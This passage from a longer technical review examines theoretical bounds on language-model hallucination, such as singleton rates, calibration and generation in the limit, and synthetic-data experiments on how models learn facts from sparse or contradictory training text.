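Any language model can serve as the classifier. It classifies a string as valid if it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would have if all |E| errors shared the total probability equally. A model that has learned to spell will usually put "Greetings. How can I help?" above the threshold and a misspelled version below it.

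For any error-free training distribution and any base model, the theorem states that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones, it is 1/364. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to strings above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to those strings. If the classifier gets 10 per cent of the test wrong, |V|/|E| is 1/364 and δ is 0.01, then err, the share of the model's output that is wrong, is at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01, or about 0.187.

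The factor of 2 arises because each half of the test contributes only half of the total. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gave that string a probability of more than 1/|E|, but the string makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The string therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier wrongly rejects valid strings that make up 10 per cent of the training distribution, those strings make up 5 per cent of the test. The training distribution then puts 10 per cent of its probability on strings below the threshold, and if δ is zero, so does the model. Almost all of the model's 10 per cent is on errors, because at most |V| valid strings fall below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

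The bound is almost exact for a birthday that never appears in the text. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The error rate must therefore be at least 99.725 per cent, and the actual rate is 99.726 per cent.

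The term δ measures calibration to the text at a single threshold, so pretraining pushes it towards zero. An auditor could estimate it by comparing the shares of real and generated text above the threshold. A small δ is a weak requirement, since a model that gives every string the same probability also meets it.

Some models make no errors, and the bound allows this because their δ is large. A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, but its output looks nothing like the training text. A model that only reproduces error-free training text also never errs, but it gives no probability to true statements missing from that text. If the possible errors outnumber the training examples, this second model's δ equals the missing mass.

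A classifier can also fail because the model is too simple. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, so it has only "out of" as context when it completes "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of". It can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and it errs at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common. More text would not fix this, but a longer memory would let the model use the pronoun at the start. Errors about arbitrary facts do require more text to fix, because no model can work out a birthday that it has never read.

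### The theorem for arbitrary facts

In Kalai and colleagues' definition of arbitrary facts, each question has a fixed set of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen uniformly at random, independently of the other questions. When a question appears in the text, the correct answer follows with some fixed probability and "I don't know" follows otherwise, so the text never contains a wrong answer. A question is a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples.

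With a probability of at least 99 per cent, whatever the training method,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. In the opposite direction, there is an efficient method that produces a perfectly calibrated model with an error rate no higher than sr plus 13/√N. For large N, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can guarantee.

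The theorem gives useful numbers only for large samples. With 1,000 training examples, the term containing N is 2.4, which exceeds any possible error rate, so the bound is uninformative. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20 per cent and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is about 8 per cent with a million examples and 19 per cent with a billion. For yes-or-no questions, the bound is uninformative at any sample size, because each question has only one wrong answer, which makes the second term 2.

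The key step in the proof concerns questions that the training data never answers. The correct answer to such a question can't have influenced the model, so we can treat it as chosen at random after training. The classifier therefore does no better on average than a coin toss for that question, whichever candidate answers it accepts.

The unavoidable errors are on these unanswered questions, not on the singletons. The method that achieves the low error rate memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and guesses only on the rest. An actual network may get singletons wrong too, and Kandpal and colleagues' results for rarely mentioned facts suggest that it often would. The theorem assumes that users ask each question as often as it comes up in the text, so errors should be more common for users who ask about obscure people more often than the text mentions them.

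Admissions of ignorance in the training text don't solve the problem. The calibrated method in the proof outputs "I don't know" to an unseen question as often as the text does for such questions, and guesses the rest of the time. A later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), also argues against the idea that removing errors from a corpus and adding abstentions would prevent most hallucinations. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the answer is unknown or not unique.

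### What error-free text leaves out

All of these theorems assume that the training text contains no errors. They explain why a model invents a birth year for the novelist whose birth year doesn't appear on any page. They don't apply to the other novelist, whose birth-year mentions are split 70/20/10, because some of those mentions are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues discuss false training text only briefly, under "garbage in, garbage out". They don't treat it formally because they consider the parallel with classification obvious. They expect errors in the text to push the error rate above their lower bounds, which is reasonable but doesn't predict which year the model will favour, as frequency matching does. A model that matches the 70/20/10 split is wrong 30 per cent of the time if A is the true year and 80 per cent of the time if B is. Neither figure depends on how many other novelists appear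 only once.

Kalai and Vempala note that they could drop the assumption that the training text is error-free by specifying separately which statements are true, but their bound would still be about statements missing from the text. In their version, a statement is a fact if the source of the training text gives it any probability. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this framework has no semantic notion of truth. If the source is Wikipedia, a model hallucinates only when it states something that Wikipedia does not contain. By that definition, a model could repeat both sides of a contradiction between two Wikipedia articles without hallucinating.

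Of the kinds of ambiguity in training text, the bounds cover only facts that hardly anyone wrote down. Kalai and Vempala assume a world that never changes, which excludes outdated answers. Kalai and colleagues judge each response using only the prompt and the response itself, and they acknowledge that this excludes cases where the right answer depends on what the user meant. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The question of when *The Office* ended is similar.

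### Experiments with facts seen once

Nobody knows the true distribution of facts for web text, so miscalibration as the theory defines it can't be measured there. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) therefore made their own distributions. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, taken from the film database IMDb.

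Miao and Kearns copied each statement a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, so that a few statements were very common and most were rare. They then sampled 10,000 statements from the result to train each model. They could vary the share of facts seen once by changing the shape of the distribution. Each trained model generated 10,000 statements, and they counted any that were not in the full set of true statements as hallucinations.

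As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. A rate of 50 per cent is consistent with the lower bound, which is the share of facts seen once minus miscalibration, because miscalibration rose as well.

The design can't completely isolate the effect of singletons. A set of 10,000 statements with no singletons contains at most 5,000 different facts, while a set of only singletons contains 10,000, so the models trained on more singletons also had more to learn. Some of the errors must come from the short memory of a bigram model, which predicts the year from the genre alone. Miao and Kearns report that models with longer memories hallucinated less but showed the same relationship.

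They then fine-tuned four pretrained transformer models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, meaning they trained them further, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name and six other details, such as a birth date and an employer. The share of singletons, or biographies seen only once, ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Models trained on sets with fewer singletons again hallucinated less, and they learned faster.

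The bound also implies that a model can hallucinate less if it is less well calibrated, so Miao and Kearns deliberately made calibration worse. They trained a bigram model on 5,000 statements and counted 312 of them, about 6 per cent, one extra time. This halved hallucination in some cases, mostly where singletons were common. Counting all 5,000 one extra time had no effect, because it left the relative frequencies unchanged.

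The larger test trained T5-small on biographies, 27.65 per cent of which appeared once. Repeating 5 per cent of the training examples ten times in the last third of training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40 per cent. The model's accuracy when prompted for individual details stayed about where it had been before the repetition, while the accuracy of a model trained without repetition kept improving slowly. Miao and Kearns think the repeated examples draw probability away from uncertain statements, where the model can't distinguish rare truths from plausible falsehoods.

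The effect depended on the architecture. In both GPT-2 models, repetition early in training reduced hallucination by 8 to 10 per cent, but late repetition increased it. In the T5 models, early repetition left the final hallucination rate unchanged. Repeating examples at both stages didn't help any of the models. Current chat models are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40 per cent figure is a poor guide to how repetition would affect them. All four models are small and old by current standards.

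Miao and Kearns warn against using the bound as an equation to calculate a model's hallucination rate. When they tried to fit exact coefficients for singletons and miscalibration, the values varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. Their results therefore support the direction of the relationship but not an exact formula for it. The results are also not a fully independent check, because the published version lists two reviewers whose initials and institutions match those of Kalai and Vempala.

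The results also bear on duplicates, which are common in web corpora. Miao and Kearns argue that removing every duplicate may be a mistake, since it leaves more facts that appear only once. But every statement in their training data was true. If many sites copied an obituary with the wrong birth year, repetition would presumably make a model overconfident in that year too.

### Objections to the bounds

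Kalai and colleagues reject the claim, made by several writers, that language models will always hallucinate. Their counterexample is a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem implies that this program is badly calibrated, but this only means that its output does not resemble the distribution of ordinary text, which hardly matters for answering questions. Kalai and colleagues therefore restrict the claim of inevitability to base models, and attribute much of the hallucination that remains after post-training to the way benchmarks grade answers.

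Das and Srivastava show that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, poor calibration alone generally could not stop an ordinary model from hallucinating, a possibility the counterexample leaves open. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements absent from its training text. A calibrated model must innovate when the missing mass is large, and a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate. A model that never innovates can't hallucinate, because every statement in the training text is true by assumption. Poor calibration therefore reduces hallucination only if it moves probability away from unseen statements, which is how Miao and Kearns explain the effect of repetition.

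Das and Srivastava also criticise a version of Kalai and Vempala's bound that uses weaker assumptions. It subtracts a term proportional to the size of the corpus:

K(n + 1)/(η|U|)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the largest possible number of true statements, |U| is the number of unseen candidate statements, and η is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If |U| is a million times K and η is 1 per cent, the term reaches 1 at about 10,000 documents, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala removed the term only by adding the assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected probability. Das and Srivastava prove bounds without the term or this added assumption, and conclude that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates.

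This strengthens the original theory more than it undermines it, but keeps the assumption that is hardest to defend, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A calculator, for example, produces correct sums that nobody has written down before. Kalai and Vempala themselves note that people know they can make up a new inequality between two large numbers and be right, but can't do the same with a book title. They suggest that language models may be able to learn the distinction.

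Many facts fall between these extremes. A novelist's first publication date narrows down her birth year without determining it, so a model that uses the date will guess correctly more often than the arbitrary-facts theorem allows. Kalai and Vempala accept that their assumptions may fail for facts that follow a weak pattern, and that real text, with several facts in each document, might lead to less hallucination than their idealised text does. The bounds are most convincing for details such as exact birthdays, which are almost impossible to infer from the rest of the text.

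### Generation in the limit

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied valid output without using probabilities, in a model called generation in the limit. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) describes the model as a game. An adversary picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a countable family and reveals its strings one by one. The player responds with new strings and wins if, from some point on, all of them belong to the adversary's language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the player can win for every countable family. By contrast, a classic result from 1967 shows that a player who sees only valid examples can't in general work out which language the adversary picked.

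A simple family of languages shows how a player can win without identifying the language. Suppose the language is either all the whole numbers, including negative ones, or all those from some negative number upwards. If the lowest number shown so far is −40, the player can't know whether −41 is allowed, and a lower number may always turn up later. The player can still win by naming ever larger positive numbers, which belong to every language in the family. However, a player who does this never names a new negative number, although infinitely many may be valid.

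Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and later Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025), formalised this trade-off between breadth and validity. As Kalai and colleagues summarise their work, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output, a failure known as mode collapse. For example, a model that names only the birthdays it has read avoids inventing dates but leaves out everyone else, while one that tries to cover everybody will get some birthdays wrong. These results assume unlimited examples, so they don't give an error rate for a model trained on a particular corpus.

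The original game, like the statistical bounds, assumes that every example is valid. *Generation from Noisy Examples* lets the adversary include a finite number of false strings. It shows that noise makes the game strictly harder in the version where a fixed number of examples must be enough whichever language the adversary picked. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) allows infinitely many false strings. It defines the noise rate as the share of the first n strings that don't belong to the language, and distinguishes a rate that falls towards zero from one that stays constant. More recent work includes *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026).

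A constant noise rate is the closest of these to web text, where false statements keep appearing. Suppose the language is either the even numbers or the odd numbers, and the adversary reveals every whole number in an order that keeps about 70 per cent of the list even. The list could be the even numbers with 30 per cent errors or the odd numbers with 70 per cent errors. If the rules allow error rates as high as 70 per cent, no player can be sure of winning, because no number belongs to both languages. If errors must stay below half, the language must be the even numbers. The majority is reliable here only because the rules limit the error rate, and a web corpus comes with no such guarantee.

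## Experiments that train models from scratch on contradictory text

An experimenter who writes the training text can set exactly how often each answer appears and train a model on that text alone, which is not possible with a web corpus. But the text must be simple enough for a program to generate, and the models must be small enough to train many times.

In the preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matches frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability, so Krestnikov tested whether trained models give it more. The first and fourth versions of the preprint reach quite different conclusions, mainly because the first used a misleading measure.

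### One correct solution and one wrong one

A program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factorisation, equation solving and differentiation, and wrote out each solution step by step in English. Krestnikov trained GPT-2-style transformers of four sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, on this text and tested them on about 5,000 new problems.

Some corpora contained random errors and others coherent errors. Random errors resemble typing mistakes. For the problem 2(x + 3), whose correct answer is 2x + 6, a random error might give 2x + 5, and the next problem would go wrong in some unrelated way. Coherent errors follow one rule throughout the corpus, much like a widespread misconception. One such rule subtracts 1 inside the bracket before multiplying, which gives 2x + 4 here and a predictable mistake in every similar problem.

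The first version relied on pair accuracy, which is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one sampled wrong solution. When the errors were random, pair accuracy rose from 65 per cent in the smallest model to 85 per cent in the largest. When the errors followed a coherent rule, it stayed between 44 and 51 per cent, about the same as guessing.

Krestnikov attributed the difference to compression. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to finding the shortest code for the text. A model can store the correct rule once and apply it everywhere, but it has to memorise random errors one at a time. A false rule takes up no more room than a true one, so the model should be as likely to learn either. On this account, training favours the answers that are easiest to compress, so it favours correct answers only when the errors have no pattern.

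### Why pair accuracy misleads

Frequency matching predicts much the same result without any role for compression. Suppose a new problem has four equally likely random errors. A model that matches frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each of the four wrong forms 0.125. Pair accuracy compares the correct solution with only one wrong form, so the model scores 100 per cent even though it gives correct and wrong solutions the same total probability. If the errors follow a coherent rule, one wrong form has the whole 0.5. The two solutions are then equally likely, so small irregularities decide each comparison and the score is near 50 per cent.

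The fourth version therefore relies on the aggregate share, which adds up all the wrong forms:

aggregate share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong form)]

In the example this is 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50 per cent, which correctly indicates no preference. The calculation requires a complete list of the wrong answers that could have arisen, which is available here because a program made the errors.

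At 86 million parameters, the aggregate share was 59.0 per cent against random errors, a modest preference for correct solutions, and 48.8 per cent against errors that followed a single coherent rule, which shows no such preference. Pair accuracy against random errors was 87.4 per cent, about 37 points above 50 per cent, but the aggregate share is the better measure and was only 9 points above. Krestnikov found the preference both in the corpus with each problem twice and in a larger one where each problem appeared once, solved either correctly or wrongly.

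The smaller models, with 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters, did not show it. Their pair accuracy exceeded their aggregate share by 53, 53 and 45 points, which implies aggregate shares of only about 12, 22 and 36 per cent. A weak model gives some probability to every string that looks like a solution, and nearly all the strings on the list are wrong. This lowers the aggregate share, so a low share doesn't show that small models favour falsehoods. The 59.0 per cent may be too low for the same reason.

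When the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors wrote their own solutions, they got 79.5 per cent of differentiation problems right, 70.4 per cent of factorisations and 61.0 per cent of equations, although half of the solutions in their training text were wrong. (They got no multi-step arithmetic right, because it requires carrying digits exactly.) Models trained on coherent errors got 56.5, 38.3 and 45.7 per cent right. Splitting probably contributes to this difference too, because when decoding favours the most probable continuation, the correct answer only has to be more probable than the most common wrong one, not all the wrong ones combined.

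The same would apply to a novelist's birth year. Suppose that 40 of 100 mentions give the correct year and twelve wrong years get five mentions each. A model that matches these frequencies and always outputs its most probable answer gives the correct year. If all 60 wrong mentions copy one obituary, the same model gives the obituary's wrong year. A model with no preference for truth can therefore give better answers than the average page, as long as the errors differ from one another.

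### More wrong solutions than right ones

Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with one, two or four solutions with random errors for every correct one, so as few as a fifth of the solutions were correct.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected from frequency matching | Measured share | Measured share, solutions of equal length | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
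| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 76.3% |

The first row shows 56.3 per cent instead of 59.0 because this test includes some problems that the main one left out. Pair accuracy falls as errors are added, which suggests that noise weakens the preference. The aggregate share also falls, but it stays above the frequency-matching value by a margin that doesn't shrink. With four errors per problem, the correct solution gets 36 per cent of the probability, compared with 20 per cent under frequency matching, though the wrong solutions together still get most of it. Each row is based on two training runs.

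Coherent errors benefit much more from being in the majority. When 40 per cent of the solutions in the corpus were correct and 60 per cent followed a single false rule, the 3.5-million-parameter model had a pair accuracy of 27.8 per cent. With 20 per cent correct and 80 per cent false, pair accuracy was 9.6 per cent, so the model found the false solution more probable in about nine pairs out of ten. Each problem had only one wrong form, so splitting between wrong forms can't distort the result.

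These percentages are the share of problems on which the model gave the correct solution a higher probability than the false one, not the probabilities themselves. A model that matched the 40/60 mix exactly on every problem would give each false solution a probability of 60 per cent and so have a pair accuracy of zero. The model scored 27.8 per cent because its probabilities varied around that mix from problem to problem.

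With random errors, pair accuracy was 63.8 per cent at 20/80, in a single run, and 59.9 per cent at 10/90. If a problem has nine equally likely errors, each makes up 10 per cent of a 10/90 mix, the same share as the correct solution. Pair accuracy therefore can't show whether correct solutions withstood a large majority of wrong ones, as the first version concluded from such results, or whether the wrong solutions were split among many different errors.

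### What remains of the compression explanation

The most striking evidence in the first version came from corpora with several false rules. For each problem, the program chose one rule at random. The 3.5-million-parameter model had a pair accuracy of 46.6 per cent with one false rule, 77.6 per cent with two and 88.3 per cent with ten. Krestnikov argued that a learner with two rules must also store which rule goes with which problem, and that this assignment has no pattern to compress. Splitting predicts the same increase, because each of two false rules gets 0.25 of the probability while the correct rule still gets 0.5.

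The fourth version treats this experiment as a negative control, meaning a test in which pair accuracy can rise without the proposed cause. It does the same with a ladder of false systems with increasing description lengths. If compressibility drove the preference for correct solutions, that preference should grow steadily as the false system takes more information to describe. The results did not support this, except on the first rung, where the description is shortest.

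In a third test, Krestnikov made the assignment of false rules to problems learnable, so that a model could work out which rule applied instead of facing a random choice. This should make the false system compact again and remove the correct answer's advantage. The aggregate share did shift. Splitting among wrong forms would not cause this by itself, because the measure already adds those forms together. But the corpora were not otherwise matched, and Krestnikov could not determine why one share fell below the frequency-matching value. Krestnikov has withdrawn the first version's claim that compression explains the preference, and now offers compression only as one interpretation of this shift.

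Another experiment with coherent errors ended each solution with a check, such as substituting the answer back into the equation. A correct solution leaves a remainder of zero, while a false one leaves a remainder that changes with the numbers in the problem. With the check, pair accuracy was 70.9 per cent at 3.5 million parameters and 60.5 per cent at 86 million. Without it, accuracy on coherent errors was 47.2 per cent at the smaller size. Each problem had a single wrong form, so splitting doesn't account for the gain. A simpler explanation is that a remainder that is always zero is easier to predict than one that varies. This would help correct claims only where the text also contains the check.

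The evidence from natural language is limited. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and altered the names in half of the training text. Random substitution might replace Paris with Kumamoto in one paragraph and another place in the next, while coherent substitution replaced Paris with Tokyo throughout. The largest model's pair accuracy was 71.4 per cent for random substitution and 45.9 per cent for coherent substitution. Because so many names could replace Paris at random, frequency matching predicts a pair accuracy near 100 per cent, so 71.4 per cent shows no preference for the original beyond what frequency explains. The paper's first version nevertheless presented the contrast as a sign that the result carried over to real text.

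The aggregate share was also inconclusive. For paragraphs with one altered name, Krestnikov listed the possible replacements, an average of 2,764 per paragraph. Even models trained only on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct name a share of 2 to 6 per cent, when it should have been near 100, because the small probabilities of thousands of wrong names added up to more than the probability of the right one. For coherent substitution, only 25 of the test paragraphs had completions of equal length. The average share on those was 52.4 per cent, with a spread of 4 points between runs, which is consistent with no preference.

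These results all come from one author's preprint on synthetic mathematics, though the code and most of the measurements are public. The experiments in which each problem appears twice used models of at most 86 million parameters. The paper also includes models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, but they were trained on other corpora, and those above a billion parameters saw less than half of their training text. Mathematics also gives correct answers an advantage that arbitrary facts lack, because a model can learn the rules of algebra from thousands of other problems, while other people's birthdays provide no evidence of the novelist's.

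### The stages of learning a person's details

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model learns such arbitrary facts. They invented a population, usually of 64,000 people, and gave each person a unique name and six details, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. They generated biographies by filling in sentence templates and shuffling the sentences. For each person, they kept some templates back for testing, so a correct answer showed that the model had learned the fact rather than memorized a sentence. Their main model had 44 million parameters.

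They measured the loss on the words that state each detail and compared it with a baseline, the loss of an ideal model that has learned how common each possible detail is but nothing about any individual. For birthplaces drawn evenly from 800 cities, this model gives each city a probability of 1 in 800.

The model reached the baseline very early in training. By then it had learned that a city follows "is a native of" and which cities are possible. Its loss then stayed at the baseline for a long time before the model began to connect particular people with particular details. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, probably because a model must train on several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the details belong to that person. If training stopped during the plateau, the model would produce a plausible but wrong birthplace for almost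 everyone, even though its training text states every birthplace.

During the plateau, the loss hardly changed, but the model increasingly directed its attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) to the person's name when predicting a detail. Zucchet and colleagues then trained a new model that used the attention patterns of a fully trained one from the start, and the plateau disappeared. The delay therefore seems to come largely from learning what to attend to, which a model has to do before it can store facts about individuals efficiently.

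### When some people appear more often than others

Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear more often than others by ranking them and drawing the person at rank i with probability proportional to 1/i^α. When α is 0, everyone appears equally often. At 0.7, the first person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. Frequent names help the model develop its lookup mechanism sooner, and it can then use the mechanism for everyone else.

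The model later does worse on the rare people because it reads about them less often. In one run, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model was confident and correct about the frequent group, but it got only about half of the details right for the others. If too much of the text is about a few people, the model overfits to them and the plateau becomes longer again. The best results came from changing the frequencies during training, starting with a small group and then including everyone equally often.

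This gives a second reason why accuracy depends on frequency. A model's chance of learning about a novelist depends on how often she appears in the training text, and also on whether the model has already trained on enough text about other people to be able to learn about her. Counting the documents about her doesn't measure the second factor.

### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who appeared in no biography. For these people, the model could at best match the baseline, by giving each city a probability of 1 in 800. Shortly after the plateau, when the model began to learn about the people in the biographies, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline, which means it was giving too much probability to particular wrong details. The confident errors therefore appeared as the model gained knowledge and were not left over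 from an earlier stage.

The hallucination bounds assume that a calibrated model guesses in proportion to frequency when it lacks a fact. The trained model did worse than that, and training did little to correct it because the loss covers only people who appear in the text. A likely cause is that the model treats an unfamiliar name like a similar familiar one, but Zucchet and colleagues did not establish this.

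The model was still less confident about people absent from its training text than about people in it, so its probabilities gave some indication of which people the text had covered. But repeated sampling is a weaker test than it would be for an ideal model. If the probability for an absent person is concentrated on a few cities, several samples may agree on the same wrong city.

Adding facts later caused a different problem. When the team continued training on new people only, accuracy on the original population collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Mixing in old biographies reduced the damage but didn't prevent the initial drop. Since the new biographies didn't contradict the old ones, the experiment shows that a model can lose a fact without training on any text that contradicts it. It doesn't show how a model replaces an outdated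 answer.

### Facts from a small part of the corpus

Real training text contains much more than biographies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar synthetic biographies with ordinary web text. They varied the biographies' share of the training text (the mixing ratio, r) and the size of the model, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a fact as learned if the model completed it exactly.

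The mixing ratio and the model's size each had a threshold below which accuracy barely improved. A 70-million-parameter model trained with 320,000 biographies had near-zero accuracy at every mixing ratio from 10 to 25 per cent, and began to improve steadily only above 30 per cent. The accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies rose from near zero at a ratio of 30 per cent to about 80 per cent at a ratio of 40 per cent. When the team held the ratio fixed and increased the model's size, they found similarly sharp thresholds, and smaller ratios required larger models.

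More training didn't solve the problem. At a mixing ratio (r) of 20 per cent, the 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after an extended run in which it had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times. As r fell, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew faster than any simple multiple of 1/r. The number of mentions is therefore a poor guide to what a model will recall unless one also knows how much other text it was learning at the same time.

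Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by limited capacity. They treat a model as if it could store M bits and had to use them where they reduce the loss most. If each fact makes up a fraction p of the biographies, one more bit spent on biographies lowers the overall loss by rp. The loss on web text falls with diminishing returns as a model grows, roughly as A/M^α plus a constant, where A and α describe the web text. One more bit spent on web text therefore lowers the overall loss by (1 − r)αA/M^(α+1). Biographies become worth storing only when

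rp > (1 − r)αA / M^(α+1)

Below this threshold, an ideal learner uses all its capacity on web text. Above it, the learner begins to store biographies and soon stores them all, because each is worth the same per bit. For small r, the frequency at which a fact must appear in the whole corpus to be stored falls in proportion to 1/M^(α+1).

To test this, Gu and colleagues varied how often different groups of biographies appeared in one corpus and found the lowest frequency at which models of various sizes reached 80 per cent accuracy. This frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152, whereas the theory predicted 1.283. At the measured exponent, doubling a model's size lets it learn facts about 2.2 times rarer. The agreement is fairly good, given that the theory describes a fully trained ideal learner.

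A rougher check tested released models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on questions based on Wikidata. The team used monthly page views of the relevant Wikipedia articles in place of frequency. Larger models reached 60 per cent accuracy on less popular subjects than smaller models did, again roughly in line with a power law. However, page views measure readers' interest and may not match the number of mentions in a private training corpus.

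These sharp thresholds can be consistent with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises gradually with the number of relevant documents, because averaging over many facts with different thresholds produces a gradual curve. Gu and colleagues note that natural facts vary in difficulty, so their thresholds are likely to differ.

One consequence is that a model can learn more facts from fewer biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept 56.25 per cent of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated them more often to fill the same amount of training text, a 410-million-parameter model learned 39.8 per cent of all the facts. When they kept 62.5 per cent, each biography appeared slightly less often, and accuracy fell back to near zero. In a test with real Wikipedia biographies, they added short summaries of each person's name, birth date and occupation, keeping the mixing ratio at 10 per cent.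 Summaries equal to 30 per cent of the biographies' length multiplied the number of facts learned by 20.

### What each design isolates

Krestnikov keeps the number of correct and wrong solutions equal and varies whether the errors follow a rule. This isolates the effect of error structure, provided the measure accounts for splitting. Zucchet and colleagues use text without rules or contradictions, so a model can answer correctly only by having read about the person in question. This isolates when a model learns facts and how uneven exposure affects that learning. Of the three, only Gu and colleagues add unrelated text that competes for the model's capacity, so they can show that a fact's chance of being learned depends on the rest of the corpus.

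None of the three experiments uses training text that gives one person two birthplaces. The closest to the novelist's case is the one that mixes correct solutions equally with solutions that follow a single false rule. The largest model scored 48.8 per cent there, close to the 50 per cent that frequency matching predicts. But those answers follow rules, and a model might behave differently when the text splits 70/20/10 on a fact that nobody can derive.

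Capacity limits in particular could keep a model's probabilities from matching the proportions in its training text. A birth year that appears in 10 per cent of the mentions of a little-known novelist may be too rare to be worth storing, even if the majority year is not. The model would then give the majority year more than its 70 per cent share. If every year is too rare, the sources' disagreement has no effect, and the model falls back on the typical birth years of novelists. Gu and colleagues' theory assumes that each fact has a single answer, so it doesn't predict which of these would happen at a given model size.

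The thresholds also matter for facts that appear exactly once. In Kalai and colleagues' theory, the method with the lowest error rate memorises all of them. A network with limited capacity would probably fail to learn most of them because it would use that capacity for text that reduces the loss more, and its errors would then exceed the theoretical minimum.

Synthetic text also leaves out much of what makes web text ambiguous. It states every fact outright, in a few dozen sentence patterns, and contains no debunkings, underspecified questions or updates to old pages. Real errors are seldom purely random or produced by a single rule. In Krestnikov's mathematical corpora, correct and wrong solutions share the same format, with no author, date or publisher attached, so a model can't learn that one kind of source tends to give different answers from another.

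## Experiments on which sources a pretrained model follows

Web pages, unlike Krestnikov's mathematical problems, usually show some sign of their source, such as a publisher's name, a formal style or frequent spelling mistakes. If text with a certain feature tends to agree with the rest of the corpus, a model can learn this. When two sources conflict, it may then favour the one with that feature, without any information about which is true.

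Suppose only two pages give a poet's birth year, one from a newspaper and one from a fan forum, and they disagree. A sentence about her that ends in "was born in" gives no hint of a source, so counting mentions would give each year a probability of 50 per cent. Newspapers and forums also disagree about many better-known people. Suppose other pages about those people agree with the newspaper nine times in ten. On those pages, a model that gives the newspaper's answer a probability of 90 per cent has an average loss of 0.33 nats, against 0.69 for an even split. Training therefore rewards favouring newspapers over forums on well-known people, and a model that has learned to do this may also do it for the poet.

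The main experiments are from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. They show that such effects can occur, but are a poor guide to their size in current models.

### Newspapers against novels

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people with five attributes each: a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a degree subject and an employer. They then gave each person a second, contradictory set of attributes. For each person, the training text had five biographies in one style with the first set and five in another style with the second. In the paper's examples, a newspaper-style biography has Olivia Hamilton born in Nanjing in 2012, while one that begins "Once upon a time" has her born in Paris in 1803.

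The team fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on this text, then tested it with pairs of short, plain statements, one for each version of a fact. The preference score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the version that the text had presented in a particular style. Both versions appeared equally often, so a score of 50 means style made no difference.

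| Comparison | All attributes | Birth date only | Employer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels | 63.9 | 80.1 | 55.0 |
| Scientific reports over novels | 61.8 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Newspapers over social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 52.5 |
| Scientific reports over social media | 59.1 | 76.0 | 54.3 |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 54.0 |

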